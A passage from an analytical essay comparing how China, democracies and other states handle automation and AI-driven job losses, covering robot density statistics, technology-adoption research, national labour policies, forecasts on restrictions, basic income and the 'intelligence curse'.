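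This fits the idea that officials fear unrest and their own superiors more than they value loyalty. But more than half of the counties did not reply even when threatened with collective action, and replying is much easier than making a payment or imposing a ban. The experiment concerned welfare, so it cannot show whether a similar threat would delay the adoption of robots.

Records of actual protests provide little information about automation. The police reported 87,000 public order disturbances for 2005, but the government has since stopped releasing regular totals. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group that collected reports of strikes and workers' protests, mostly from social media, recorded 1,794 in 2023 and 1,509 in 2024. It closed in June 2025. Most of these disputes were over unpaid wages. If a factory automated and workers protested because it was late paying their final wages,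 the record would probably list unpaid wages as the cause. The fall in 2024 could as easily reflect better censorship as fewer protests.

In Sheehan's surveys, about a dozen policy advisers moved the risk to jobs from sixth to second place among seven AI risks. In 2026 they ranked it far ahead of the five risks below. The surveys give a rare view of which concerns reach people close to the government, though Sheehan warns of selection bias and says the rankings may not reflect deeply held beliefs. Official documents had also begun to mention the risk to jobs by then, so some advisers may have been repeating the official line. Still, such a large rise is consistent with the change in the documents.

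Sheehan suspects that the advisers were calm earlier because China's income per person had grown about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020 while whole industries disappeared, so officials had learned that growth would take care of displaced workers. The outcry over robotaxis in Wuhan came when wages and hiring were already weak. It was small compared with the millions of votes in Frey and colleagues' study, but the taxi company's letter and the online complaints were specifically about robotaxis, so officials knew what they could pause. US officials could not tell from a vote for Trump in Michigan which technology the voter wanted paused, if any.

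Sheehan notes that a government with strict censorship also watches closely for what makes people angry. Chinese leaders now seem to worry about public anxiety over AI as well as job losses. An article in the official Science and Technology Daily called for "technological anxiety" to be kept under control and for online platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind without AI. If platforms suppress complaints from displaced workers along with these warnings, officials will lose one of their few ways of finding out how much harm automation is doing.

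## Comparing how fast countries adopt robots and AI

If voters or anxious officials slowed automation much, countries with different kinds of government should install machines at different rates. China is far ahead of every democracy in the number of machines. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and 59 percent of the world total. But China also has far more factory workers than any other country, and it no longer leads once we adjust for the number of workers.

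### Robots per worker

Robot density, the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees, adjusts for a country's size. The densities in the table come from IFR's *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* for 2024 and Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur* for 2025. China's stock is from IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), and the other stocks are calculated from the country shares in IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots*. The last column shows installations divided by the number of manufacturing employees implied by each country's 2024 density.

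| Country | Installed in 2025 | Stock in 2024 | Density in 2024 | Density in 2025 | New robots per 10,000 employees in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 2,027,000 | 166 | 193 | 29 |
| United States | 38,500 | 392,000 | 307 | 323 | 30 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 452,000 | 446 | 452 | 36 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 392,000 | 1,220 | 1,066 | 93 |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | 280,000 | 449 | 469 | 40 |
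| Singapore | – | about 37,000 | 818 | 873 | – |

Singapore's stock is a rough estimate that assumes 450,000 manufacturing employees. A small country can reach a very high density with few robots.

Relative to its workforce, China bought about as many robots in 2025 as the United States, and fewer than Germany or Japan. But many of the robots bought in the older industrial countries probably replaced worn-out ones, while most of China's robots are fairly new. China's density therefore rose by 27, compared with 20 in Germany, 16 in the United States and 6 in Japan. Singapore's rose by 55. South Korea's fell by 154 even though its factories installed 30,000 robots that year, so the IFR has probably revised its count of workers or robots there.

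Countries that protect workers strongly can also automate heavily. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) ranks Sweden fifth in the world, with a robot density of 392, and Denmark sixth, with 352. Both countries have strong unions and pay generous unemployment benefits.

### How China fell from third place to 22nd

Until 2026 the IFR published much higher robot densities for China. Its *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) reported 322 for 2021, and its *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) ranked China third in the world for 2023. The IFR first gave China's density for 2024 as 567, which also ranked third, but in April 2026 it restated that figure as 166, which ranked 22nd.

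The number of robots had not changed. The IFR had divided it by a different number of workers:

2,027,000 robots at 567 per 10,000 employees implies about 36 million employees;

2,027,000 robots at 166 per 10,000 employees implies about 122 million employees.

The narrow count is close to the number of manufacturing employees in "urban non-private units", a category in Chinese statistics that leaves out most private firms. The IFR now uses employment figures from China's National Economic Census. By the census figures, China has never overtaken the United States in robot density, though its density has grown by 147 percent since 2020, from about 78 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. Over the same period, density grew by about 35 percent in the European Union and 24 percent in North America.

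The choice of employee count could reverse a conclusion about political systems. With a count of 36 million employees, China would have installed 99 new robots per 10,000 employees in 2025, more than South Korea. A researcher using that figure could easily conclude that a government without elections automates faster than any democracy. The broad count is better for comparing countries because it also covers private firms.

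However, a national average does not show how robot use differs between industries. An electronics worker in Dongguan may work among as many robots as a German worker does, while a garment worker may never see one. According to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), makers of electronics, cars, and metal goods and machinery installed 72 percent of China's new robots in 2025. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that installations in the textile industry fell by 92 percent.

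Popa also notes that the IFR's president, Jane Heffner, is an executive at Teradyne Robotics, a robot maker. Heffner credits China's success to its national robotics strategy. That may be right, but robot makers gain from such strategies, and the installation figures cannot separate the strategy's effect from other changes in Chinese industry.

### Do democracies adopt technology faster?

Studies of many countries and technologies have mostly found that democracies adopt new technologies faster. Comin and Hobijn (2005), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, used records of 20 technologies in 23 industrial economies over 215 years. They reasoned that producers of an old technology will lobby for rules against a new one only if those rules could stop customers from switching. If the new technology is far better, customers will switch anyway. Political institutions that make lobbying easy should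 therefore slow only new technologies that have a close competitor.

Comin and Hobijn expected lobbying to be easiest where courts are weak, lawmakers face few constraints, and the regime is undemocratic or military. In such countries, technologies with a close competitor did spread more slowly than technologies without one. This is better evidence of lobbying than a simple ranking of countries, because if dictatorships adopted late only because they were poor, they should have been late with both kinds of technology.

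One of their examples is imperial China, where boat owners, and officials who profited from moving the rice tribute by canal, obstructed railways. By the end of the 19th century, China had 829 km of track. Spain had 13 times as much, although China is about 19 times its size. Spain was nearly as autocratic as China until 1875, but it had no navigable rivers and so no boat owners to protect.

By this argument, the political system should make little difference to how fast countries adopt robots, because Comin and Hobijn list robots among six technologies that were far more productive than their predecessors. The list involves some judgment, since it includes railways even though the Chinese example depends on canals having been a close competitor. The 23 economies are essentially today's rich democracies, so the undemocratic cases come from their past. The lobbyists in the model are companies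 selling an old technology, while the people most likely to resist AI are workers, who may find it easier to organise in a democracy.

Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, studied the spread of the internet between 1991 and 2001. In 2000, 12 percent of people in the average democracy were online, compared with 2 percent in the average autocracy. Democracies were richer, but they still led among middle-income countries, by 6 percent to 2 percent, and among rich ones, by nearly 30 percent to 17 percent.

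Milner also followed countries over time and adjusted for income, population and urbanisation. Each additional point on a scale from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic) was associated with about 3 percent more users, so a ten-point rise would correspond to about a third more. The true effect could be smaller, because statisticians have since shown that Milner's type of model does not fully remove lasting differences between countries.

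Milner's explanation for the gap in internet adoption does not apply to robots. Autocrats had reason to fear the internet because it let people read uncensored news and organise, but welding robots do not threaten anyone's control of information. China's leaders shared this fear but needed the internet for economic growth, on which their legitimacy depended. Stier argues in *Internet diffusion and regime type* that democracies lead at first and that autocracies adopt at similar rates once the economic benefits outweigh the political risks. This fits China, where about 80 percent of people were online by mid-2025, through an elaborate system of filters. Chatbots pose some of the same political risk, so China's regulators review their content before the public can use them.

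Other research supports a democratic advantage but does not settle the question. In *Why Democracies Outgrow Autocracies in the Long Run* (2015), Carl Henrik Knutsen found faster technological change in democracies, using some data from as early as the 19th century. But he inferred technological change from growth that labour and capital do not explain, which also includes the effects of better management and recovery from wars. *Trade Liberalization, Democratization and Technology Adoption* (2014), which covers 1980 to 2000, found in its simplest comparisons that both democracy and open trade were associated with greater use of technology. China opened its economy without becoming a democracy, so it may have gained much of the benefit through trade.

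Rivalry between states could also affect how fast they adopt technology. *How Global Competition Accelerates National Technology Adoption*, a summary of work by Milner and Sondre Ulvund Solstad, links faster adoption to the structure of the international system. If that is right, the Chinese and US governments would promote AI largely in response to each other, whatever their own citizens thought.

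### Wages and ageing

Low wages should have slowed China's adoption of robots. CSIS puts average factory pay in 2016 at $3.60 an hour in China and $21.60 in the United States. At those wages, a $50,000 robot that replaces two people who each work 2,000 hours a year would save an American factory $86,400 a year and pay for itself in about seven months. In China, the same robot would save $14,400 a year and take about three and a half years to pay for itself.

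In 2023 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, calculated that Chinese manufacturers used 12 times as many robots as American ones after adjusting for wages, and credited government policy for much of the gap. But the calculation used the IFR's old figure for China's robot density. Using the broad count of workers instead would cut the ratio to about three and a half. That ratio still suggests that something other than wages drives Chinese adoption, though subsidies are only one possibility.

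Another is a shortage of workers. Xiao (2020), in *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*, interviewed Shen Kaikai, who owned a factory in Zhejiang with about 250 workers. Wages had risen by 64 percent between 2011 and 2016, and Shen still struggled to hire. When a machine replaced people, Shen retrained them and moved them to other work, sometimes on a new production line. Shen acknowledged that this was possible because the factory automated slowly and on a small budget.

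Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the effect of ageing more systematically in *Demographics and Automation* (2022). They measured ageing as the growth in the ratio of workers aged 56 and over to those aged 21 to 55. The younger group does most of the manual work in factories, so when it shrinks, employers have more reason to buy robots. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in robot adoption from the early 1990s to 2014. To check that ageing was the cause, they also predicted ageing from birth rates decades earlier, which robots could not have influenced.

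Ageing populations could explain much of the high robot density in Germany, Japan and South Korea, all of them democracies. China is now ageing fast too, but politics is part of the explanation there. Its shortage of young workers is partly a result of the one-child policy, which an elected government would have found very hard to impose. Ageing leaves most of the variation between countries unexplained, and differences in industry probably account for a good part of the rest. South Korea, for example, specialises in electronics and cars.

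### Who uses AI

Measures of AI use are even less consistent than measures of robot density. Microsoft estimated that about 16 percent of working-age people in China used generative AI in late 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States, 31 percent in South Korea, 61 percent in Singapore and 64 percent in the United Arab Emirates. But China's official internet survey, by the China Internet Network Information Center, found 515 million users by June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its own products and adjusts them for other devices, so it may miss many people who use Chinese apps on their phones. The Chinese survey relies on what people report and may count someone who tried a chatbot once.

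Figures for companies cover different kinds of firm:

| Place | Share of firms using AI | Firms covered | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 10 or more employees | 2025 |
| European Union | 20% | 10 or more employees | 2025 |
| United States | about 18% | At least one employee | End of 2025 |
| Singapore | 14.5% of smaller firms, 62.5% of larger ones | Most of the economy | 2024 |
| China | More than 30% | Manufacturers with revenue of at least 20 million yuan | End of 2025 |

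The Chinese figure omits small firms, so it is not directly comparable with the American one. In the European Union, about 30 percent of firms with 50 to 249 employees used AI in 2025, as did 55 percent of larger firms. A manufacturer with revenue of 20 million yuan, or nearly $3 million, is not a large company, so the EU's medium-sized firms may be the fairest comparison. On that basis, China is not clearly ahead or behind.

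Income explains some of the differences between countries. Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, found in 2025 that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per person used Claude about 0.7 percent more per working-age person. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so this finding does not directly apply to Chinese users.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that observers overrate China's technological power because they look at what it invents and neglect how widely its firms use new technology. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), Ding separated the indicators in a global innovation index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China's average rank was about 14th for invention and 47th for diffusion. Ding also pointed to the slow spread of cloud computing and industrial software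 among Chinese businesses.

In Ding's view, a technology that many industries can use, such as electricity or AI, benefits a country most when it has many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to each business, not just a few brilliant laboratories. The World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace* describes a similar obstacle. A Chinese company with 20 or 30 employees may have nobody to lead the change, but still has to work out which of its processes are ready for AI.

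The new robot density figure, which ranks China 19th in the world, supports Ding's argument about a diffusion deficit. Factory robots looked like a clear exception to that deficit when the IFR ranked China third. China now ranks much lower for its use of robots than for its share of the market, and Chinese brands supply 55 percent of the robots the country installs.

Evidence on AI since 2023 is less favourable to Ding. The official count of Chinese generative AI users rose from 249 million to 515 million in the first half of 2025. Cheap Chinese models may have removed part of the problem, because anyone with a phone can use a chatbot without an engineer's help. But Ding's argument is mainly about productive use in ordinary firms, which does not include a student asking a chatbot for help with an essay. To test it, researchers would need to ask Chinese and foreign firms of the same size and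 industry the same questions, including how many employees use AI and for which tasks.

A diffusion deficit would also change how we interpret slow adoption. If small Chinese firms lack engineers, AI may displace few of their workers even if officials do nothing to protect those jobs.

### Singapore

Identifying the effects of performance legitimacy requires evidence from more countries than China. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and campaigns largely on its record of prosperity and competent government. It also faces real but uneven elections, and in 2025 it won about 66 percent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats. A fall in vote share can warn the party that it is losing support, while China's Communist Party gets no such electoral warning.

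Singapore's government promotes automation heavily. Its 2026 budget let companies deduct from their taxable income four times what they spend on AI, for up to 50,000 Singapore dollars of spending a year. At the 17 percent corporate tax rate, a company that spends 10,000 dollars saves 6,800 in tax, about two thirds of the cost, compared with 1,700 under an ordinary deduction.

Singapore protects its citizens mainly through training. Singaporeans aged 40 and over have received 4,000 dollars in training credits, and those who train full-time can get an allowance of up to 3,000 dollars a month for two years. The government long resisted unemployment benefits, but in 2025 it introduced payments of up to 6,000 dollars over six months for lower- and middle-income people who lose their jobs involuntarily. The law does not require employers to pay severance, though many do.

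Foreigners fill about four in ten jobs in Singapore. Employers pay a monthly levy for many of them and face limits on how many they can hire, which makes machines relatively cheaper. Work permit holders who lose their jobs must leave the country unless they find another employer. In 2020, during the pandemic, the number of employed foreigners, excluding domestic workers, fell by about 181,000, while the number of employed citizens and permanent residents rose by nearly 15,000. These losses, which automation did not cause, show how Singapore can shift job losses onto people who cannot vote.

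### Vietnam

Vietnam is the closest political match to China. Its communist party allows no competitors and relies heavily on growth to justify its rule. The country aims for growth of at least 10 percent a year from 2026 to 2030. In December 2024 the party's Politburo made science, technology and digital transformation a national priority, and a year later the National Assembly passed a law on AI. But wages are low, and foreign companies own many of the largest export factories. Samsung's managers may have more influence than Vietnamese officials over how many robots the company's factories there use.

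On paper, Vietnamese workers have more protection from technological change than many Americans do. An employer that dismisses people because of new technology must draw up a workforce plan and, if there are new jobs, give existing staff priority for retraining. Unemployment insurance pays 60 percent of a worker's recent average wage, up to a ceiling, for three to twelve months. But it covers only about a third of the workforce, so most people who lose work depend on their families or take informal jobs.

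Vietnam has few foreign workers, and many of them are managers or specialists, so it cannot shift job losses from automation onto foreign workers as Singapore can. Vietnam also sends more than 150,000 of its own people a year to work in places such as Japan and Taiwan. If factories there automate, some of the loss will fall on Vietnamese families who depend on the money these workers send home.

### The United Arab Emirates

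No election can remove the ruling families of the United Arab Emirates. Their claim to rule rests on dynasty, sharing oil wealth with citizens, and results. The country appointed a minister for AI in 2017, and Abu Dhabi, its richest emirate, has budgeted 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) to build AI into all of its government's work by 2027. If Microsoft's figures are right, people in the UAE already use AI more than people in any other country.

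Citizens make up only about a tenth of the population of the United Arab Emirates, and many work for the government. Private companies with at least 50 employees must raise the share of Emiratis in their skilled jobs by two percentage points a year, to reach 10 percent by the end of 2026. In 2025 a company owed 108,000 dirhams a year for each Emirati it failed to hire. This rule protects citizens' jobs without slowing automation, since a company can replace foreign accountants with software and still meet its quota.

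Since 2023 most employees, including foreigners, have had to carry insurance that pays 60 percent of basic salary for up to three months after a job loss. But a foreigner who does not find other work usually has to leave within months, and any longer unemployment then becomes a problem for their family in India, Pakistan or the Philippines.

The more foreign workers a country has, the more its government can protect citizens in this way. If machines removed a tenth of all jobs, Singapore could in principle keep every citizen in work by cutting foreign employment by a quarter, and the Emirates by about a ninth. This assumes that citizens could and would do the foreigners' remaining jobs, which is doubtful in construction. China cannot do the same, because its migrants are citizens. Its cities can send migrants back to the countryside, but the national government remains responsible for them.

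Elected governments also shift losses onto foreigners. In the United States, a software engineer on an H-1B visa, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change immigration status or leave. West Germany stopped recruiting foreign workers in 1973 as its economy weakened, though many of those already there stayed and brought their families. Courts and the right to long-term residence limited how far the government could shift losses onto these workers, whereas most foreign workers in the Emirates never gain such a right.

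## Published forecasts for advanced AI

Nobody can yet measure how governments will treat AI that could do most jobs, but events in 2026 already test some of the premises behind the forecasts.

### Will fear of unrest slow China?

Scanlon predicts that China may prove "structurally less capable of disruptive AI diffusion than many assume". She argues that AI threatens the Communist Party's bargain with the public, and that officials who fear protests, strikes and online anger will back down once job losses are visible.

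In March 2026, however, Shujing He, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, said that spreading and improving AI appeared "for now" to matter more to Chinese policymakers than dealing with job losses in advance. Her comment appeared in a Reuters story that Gulf Today published as *China hopes AI deployment will boost productivity* (2026). According to Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs*, she added that stressing AI's benefits leaves the government room to respond later.

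A government that deploys automation first and slows down after a public outcry, as regulators seem to have done with Wuhan's robotaxis in 2024, would fit both forecasts. Scanlon and Shujing He differ only on what officials will do before anyone complains.

There is decent evidence that Chinese leaders are worried. Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears* cites a Wall Street Journal report that warnings from China's largest employers left a vice premier "shaken". Sheehan cautiously relays a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng became concerned about AI and jobs and commissioned a study. Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at a think tank under the planning commission, warned that widespread layoffs could cause unrest, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025). Shujing He sees little hostility to AI in China, so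 these fears may be exaggerated, but Scanlon's argument depends only on officials expecting trouble.

Local targets support Shujing He's argument. A Chongqing action plan from December 2025 aimed for a penetration rate above 70 percent in 2026, a year before the national deadline. About six weeks after the State Council published its employment-first plan, Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set a target of more than 90 percent for 2030. Chongqing's officials apparently did not see national concern about jobs as a reason to slow down. The national government also has long-term reasons to hurry. Gulf Times reports that about 300 million Chinese people will retire over the next decade and that the 2026 growth target, 4.5 to 5 percent, is the lowest since the 1990s.

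The rules of October 2026, Opinion No. 29, give each forecast some support. The order to manage the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries applies before any protest, as Scanlon would expect. But according to Xinhua's summary, one of the document's six areas is a system for monitoring job losses, giving early warning of them and responding to them. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan* describes a similar instruction in the June employment plan. A government that meant to promote AI now and respond to job losses later would need such a system. The General Office also did not adopt much stricter ideas. According to Stephen G., Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation had suggested that China could stop companies from replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in any one position.

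Robotaxis need licences and are visible to the public, while software that replaces office staff needs no licence and attracts little attention. Scanlon's forecast is therefore more plausible for machines on the street than for office software, but many economists expect the first large job losses in office work.

Scanlon's forecast would look wrong if layoffs in a labour-intensive industry set off protests and officials kept approving the machines at the same rate. Shujing He's would look wrong if officials refused a safe and profitable AI project purely because of a job assessment, without any protest or accident.

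### Voters, companies and rivalry in the United States

One forecast for the democracies is that voters will force restrictions, since most Americans already think AI is developing too fast. The opposing forecast is that business influence and rivalry with China will prevent restrictions.

The most drastic restriction before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) notes that people in industry and government were already calling for a pause on the most advanced AI. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill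 would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

The sponsors are mainly concerned about losing control of AI, but the first definition would probably also cover an AI that could do most office jobs. The Act would therefore protect far more jobs than any of the layoff notice laws, though it would do nothing for people who lose their jobs to existing AI.

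Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December. Reason reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A bill stalling for ten weeks is weak evidence about what voters can achieve, because elections take time to change policy. Several possible candidates for president in 2028 have hurried to publish plans for AI, including Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California.

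President Trump's statements fit the opposing forecast better. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). The condition he set in early November suggests that rivalry with China matters to him, though a president who dislikes regulation anyway might use it as a convenient reason.

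Business influence explains less than expected. Cappelletti points out that Trump's resistance to oversight put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and several employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill. However, a company can want safety rules for powerful AI and still want to sell software that replaces accountants. These events don't show how AI companies would respond to a law limiting such sales.

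Rivalry can block restrictions even when both countries would like them. Suppose each government scores 3 if both slow down and 0 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores −5. Each scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they get 0 instead of the 3 they could get by agreeing to slow down. Sanders argues for such an agreement and compares it to the nuclear treaty between Reagan and Gorbachev. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

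This reasoning applies mainly to developing powerful AI and to industries that compete abroad. A country that restricts factory robots, for example, may lose orders to one that does not. The reasoning applies less to local services, because China gains nothing if San Francisco keeps its taxi drivers. California's ban on replacing school staff and New York's refusal to legalise driverless taxis both concern such services, and both remained in place despite the rivalry.

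Competition limits worker protection in China too. Sheehan asks whether exporters can afford to keep workers whose jobs they have automated. He thinks they may be better able to do so than 25 years ago, because China now dominates many supply chains. It would become harder if Western companies used robots to bring production home, which an adviser whom Stephen G. interviewed expects. Rivalry also affects the central government's budget. MERICS's *China's next five-year bet* cites a Bloomberg report of plans for up to 500 billion yuan in extra subsidies for chip companies, about three times what the unemployment insurance fund spent on jobless people in 2025.

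The forecast that voters will force restrictions on AI would be wrong if candidates who promised limits won in 2028 and Congress still passed none. The forecast that business interests and rivalry with China will prevent restrictions would be wrong if Congress passed a binding limit on replacing workers while China had no comparable rule.

### When growth no longer brings jobs

Chinese labour economists have begun to plan for AI that could do most cognitive and physical work. The introduction to Cai Fang's book on China's employment, translated in *Cai Fang* (2026), describes two phases. At present, AI destroys some jobs and creates others that need more skill, so more educated workers gain at the expense of less educated ones. Once AI matches or surpasses human intelligence and controls robots, it will tend to replace all human jobs, however skilled.

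In *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*, Cai (2026) writes that language models already perform many white-collar tasks about as well as the average person, which hurts young people with entry-level skills and older people less used to the technology. He expects AI to reach the most expert office work next, and robots to displace manual workers on a large scale. Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) also expects knowledge workers to suffer first, and reports that employers in occupations exposed to AI ask more of junior applicants.

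Stephen G. suggests that low-wage workers could be the most vulnerable in China, where robots already serve food and deliver room service. But low wages also protect them. A Chinese clothing manufacturer kept using experienced workers and left an automated production line idle because the line cost too much to start up.

Job losses might come gradually. Drago and Laine (*The Intelligence Curse*, 2025) expect large companies to stop hiring juniors, then use a recession as a reason to dismiss the juniors they have, and then do the same at each higher level. Rules on dismissals would not cover the first stage.

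Mass unemployment would also undermine insurance that wages pay for. Suppose benefits equal 40 percent of the average wage and everybody without work receives them. If u is the share of the workforce that is unemployed, a contribution rate of c balances the fund when

c(1 − u) = 0.4u, so c = 0.4u/(1 − u).

With 5 percent of the workforce unemployed, contributions of about 2.1 percent of wages are enough to fund benefits. The required rate rises to 10 percent with 20 percent unemployed, and to 40 percent with half the workforce unemployed. Raising contributions would also encourage further automation by making workers more expensive compared with machines. Governments would have to fund benefits by taxing profits, capital or consumption instead.

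China's leaders could keep output growing and still visibly fail on jobs. Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, told a forum that such a gap between growth and jobs is temporary, according to Yicai Global. He compared it to the "Engels' pause" of the Industrial Revolution, when output rose but wages stagnated. In Britain, that pause lasted decades, long enough to cover a working life.

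A contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* (2026) doubts that automation will cause mass unemployment. The contributor argues that when machines take over some tasks, people move to those where they still have a comparative advantage, meaning the work they do least badly relative to machines. Early evidence from Anthropic showed slower hiring of young workers but no rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations.

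Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect that people will find work, but it does not guarantee a living wage. In an example from Drago and Laine, an AI system does one junior employee's work for $10,000 a year. No employer would then pay a person much more than $10,000 for the same work. People would earn more only in tasks where AI was more expensive or customers wanted a human. The optimistic forecast would therefore be wrong if employment stayed steady but wages fell for years in many occupations at once.

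### Cai Fang's case for basic income and subsidised services

Cai thinks that targeted welfare will stop working as AI improves, because once AI spreads through every industry, officials will not know which skills will last or which workers are at risk. Without that knowledge, they cannot direct training at particular groups or limit benefits to displaced workers. Cai concludes that social security should become more universal, and that the government should pay for most education and training throughout life.

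According to Scanlon, he urged Beijing in February 2026 to explore a universal basic income. By June, his wording in the Party School's newspaper was more cautious. He treated basic income as a model for improving existing programmes, through a larger minimum living allowance with wider coverage, minimum wages closer to what people need to live on, and an unconditional basic pension for all older people. The pension is probably the easiest of these to reconcile with Xi's warnings about idleness, since few people expect pensioners to work.

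Paying 1,000 yuan a month to 300 million older people would still be expensive. It would cost 3.6 trillion yuan a year, about an eighth of general public spending in 2025, though savings on the pensions it replaced would offset part of that.

Cai also wants to subsidise "Baumol jobs", named after the economist William Baumol. A string quartet needs as many musicians as it did two centuries ago, but their pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become relatively expensive. Cai observes that such services tend to absorb workers as other industries automate. Scanlon gives performing arts as an example, and says he would also support businesses with "nostalgic value", such as physical bookshops.

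Subsidizing 10 million such jobs at a third of the average migrant wage would cost about 200 billion yuan a year, far less than the pension. It would also keep people in work, which fits the party's promise of employment. But local governments would probably run the scheme, and they are short of money. In Cai's second phase, machines could also do these jobs, so people would keep them only where customers or the state preferred a human.

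Korinek (2022) considers it reasonable for governments to encourage work if it brings benefits such as social connections or political stability, but suspects that in the long run society would do better to provide those benefits in other ways. A Chinese leadership that fears unrest may value stability more and subsidize work for longer.

Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Reuters that China's population could not cope with the shock without some kind of basic income. If wages fell and youth unemployment rose for several years, and China had neither a basic income nor serious unrest, that would be evidence against her forecast. Cai's forecast that skills will stop protecting workers would be wrong if experts kept their pay advantage after AI had matched them at most of their tasks.

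In the United States, the economist David Autor would rather give people shares in the AI economy than a basic income, which he says requires continual transfers from the rich. Noema's *How The ‘AI Job Shock’ Will Differ From The ‘China Trade Shock’* quotes him as calling shares a "hedge", because most people own little besides their ability to work. The government could, for example, open an investment account for every child. A later government might find it harder to take away assets that people already own, which would partly answer Krusell and Ríos-Rull's doubt that voters can rely on future compensation. In June 2026 Sanders proposed a similar national policy, a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies.

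### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine doubt that governments would want to do any of this. Most states depend on taxes from productive people and their employers, so they have a reason to provide schools, courts and safety nets. If AI produced most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diverse economies.

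Some forecasters expect a state's dependence on AI revenue to be worse for its citizens than dependence on oil. Oil runs out eventually, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and a state that lives off oil still needs people as officials and soldiers. AI could replace those officials and soldiers. Competition between countries would add to the problem, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay for a basic income might fall behind one that did not.

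Oil states have had mixed results, however. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies that each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. To explain the difference, Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt.

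By that reasoning, a Chinese government afraid of unrest would spend more on its people as they lost their jobs. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler could return to repression once the threat had passed, and that AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt nearly impossible. They expect autocracies to succumb to the curse and think democracy is probably necessary to escape it. Their reply is weaker if mass layoffs come before machines can do the work of the police and the army, because leaders will still depend on officers and soldiers whose relatives are losing their jobs.

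China's size is another difficulty. The United Arab Emirates can provide for its citizens partly because it has so few, while China would have to divide its AI revenue among 1.4 billion people. China's existing pensions are also discouraging, because the state arranges far larger ones for former city employees than for elderly villagers, who have less influence.

Norway is the main counterexample among democracies. It gets about 30 percent of its public revenue from oil, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per resident. But it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil. Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those already fairly democratic avoided this effect. That gives today's rich democracies some reason for confidence.

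Elected governments spend heavily on pensioners, who produce little that a government can tax, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. A person who had never worked might get less sympathy from other voters. People without jobs also cannot strike, and the American dockworkers owed their protection more to the threat of a strike than to their votes. Democracies could therefore look after displaced workers less well than pensioners.

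Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country, and a large rise in that share would suggest that the curse had begun. But Norway relies on such income and still spends generously, so researchers would also have to track spending. The forecast would be wrong for a democracy if taxes on AI companies came to provide most government revenue while spending per person on schools, health and income support still kept up with national income. It would be wrong for China if the same happened when leaders had little reason to fear unrest.
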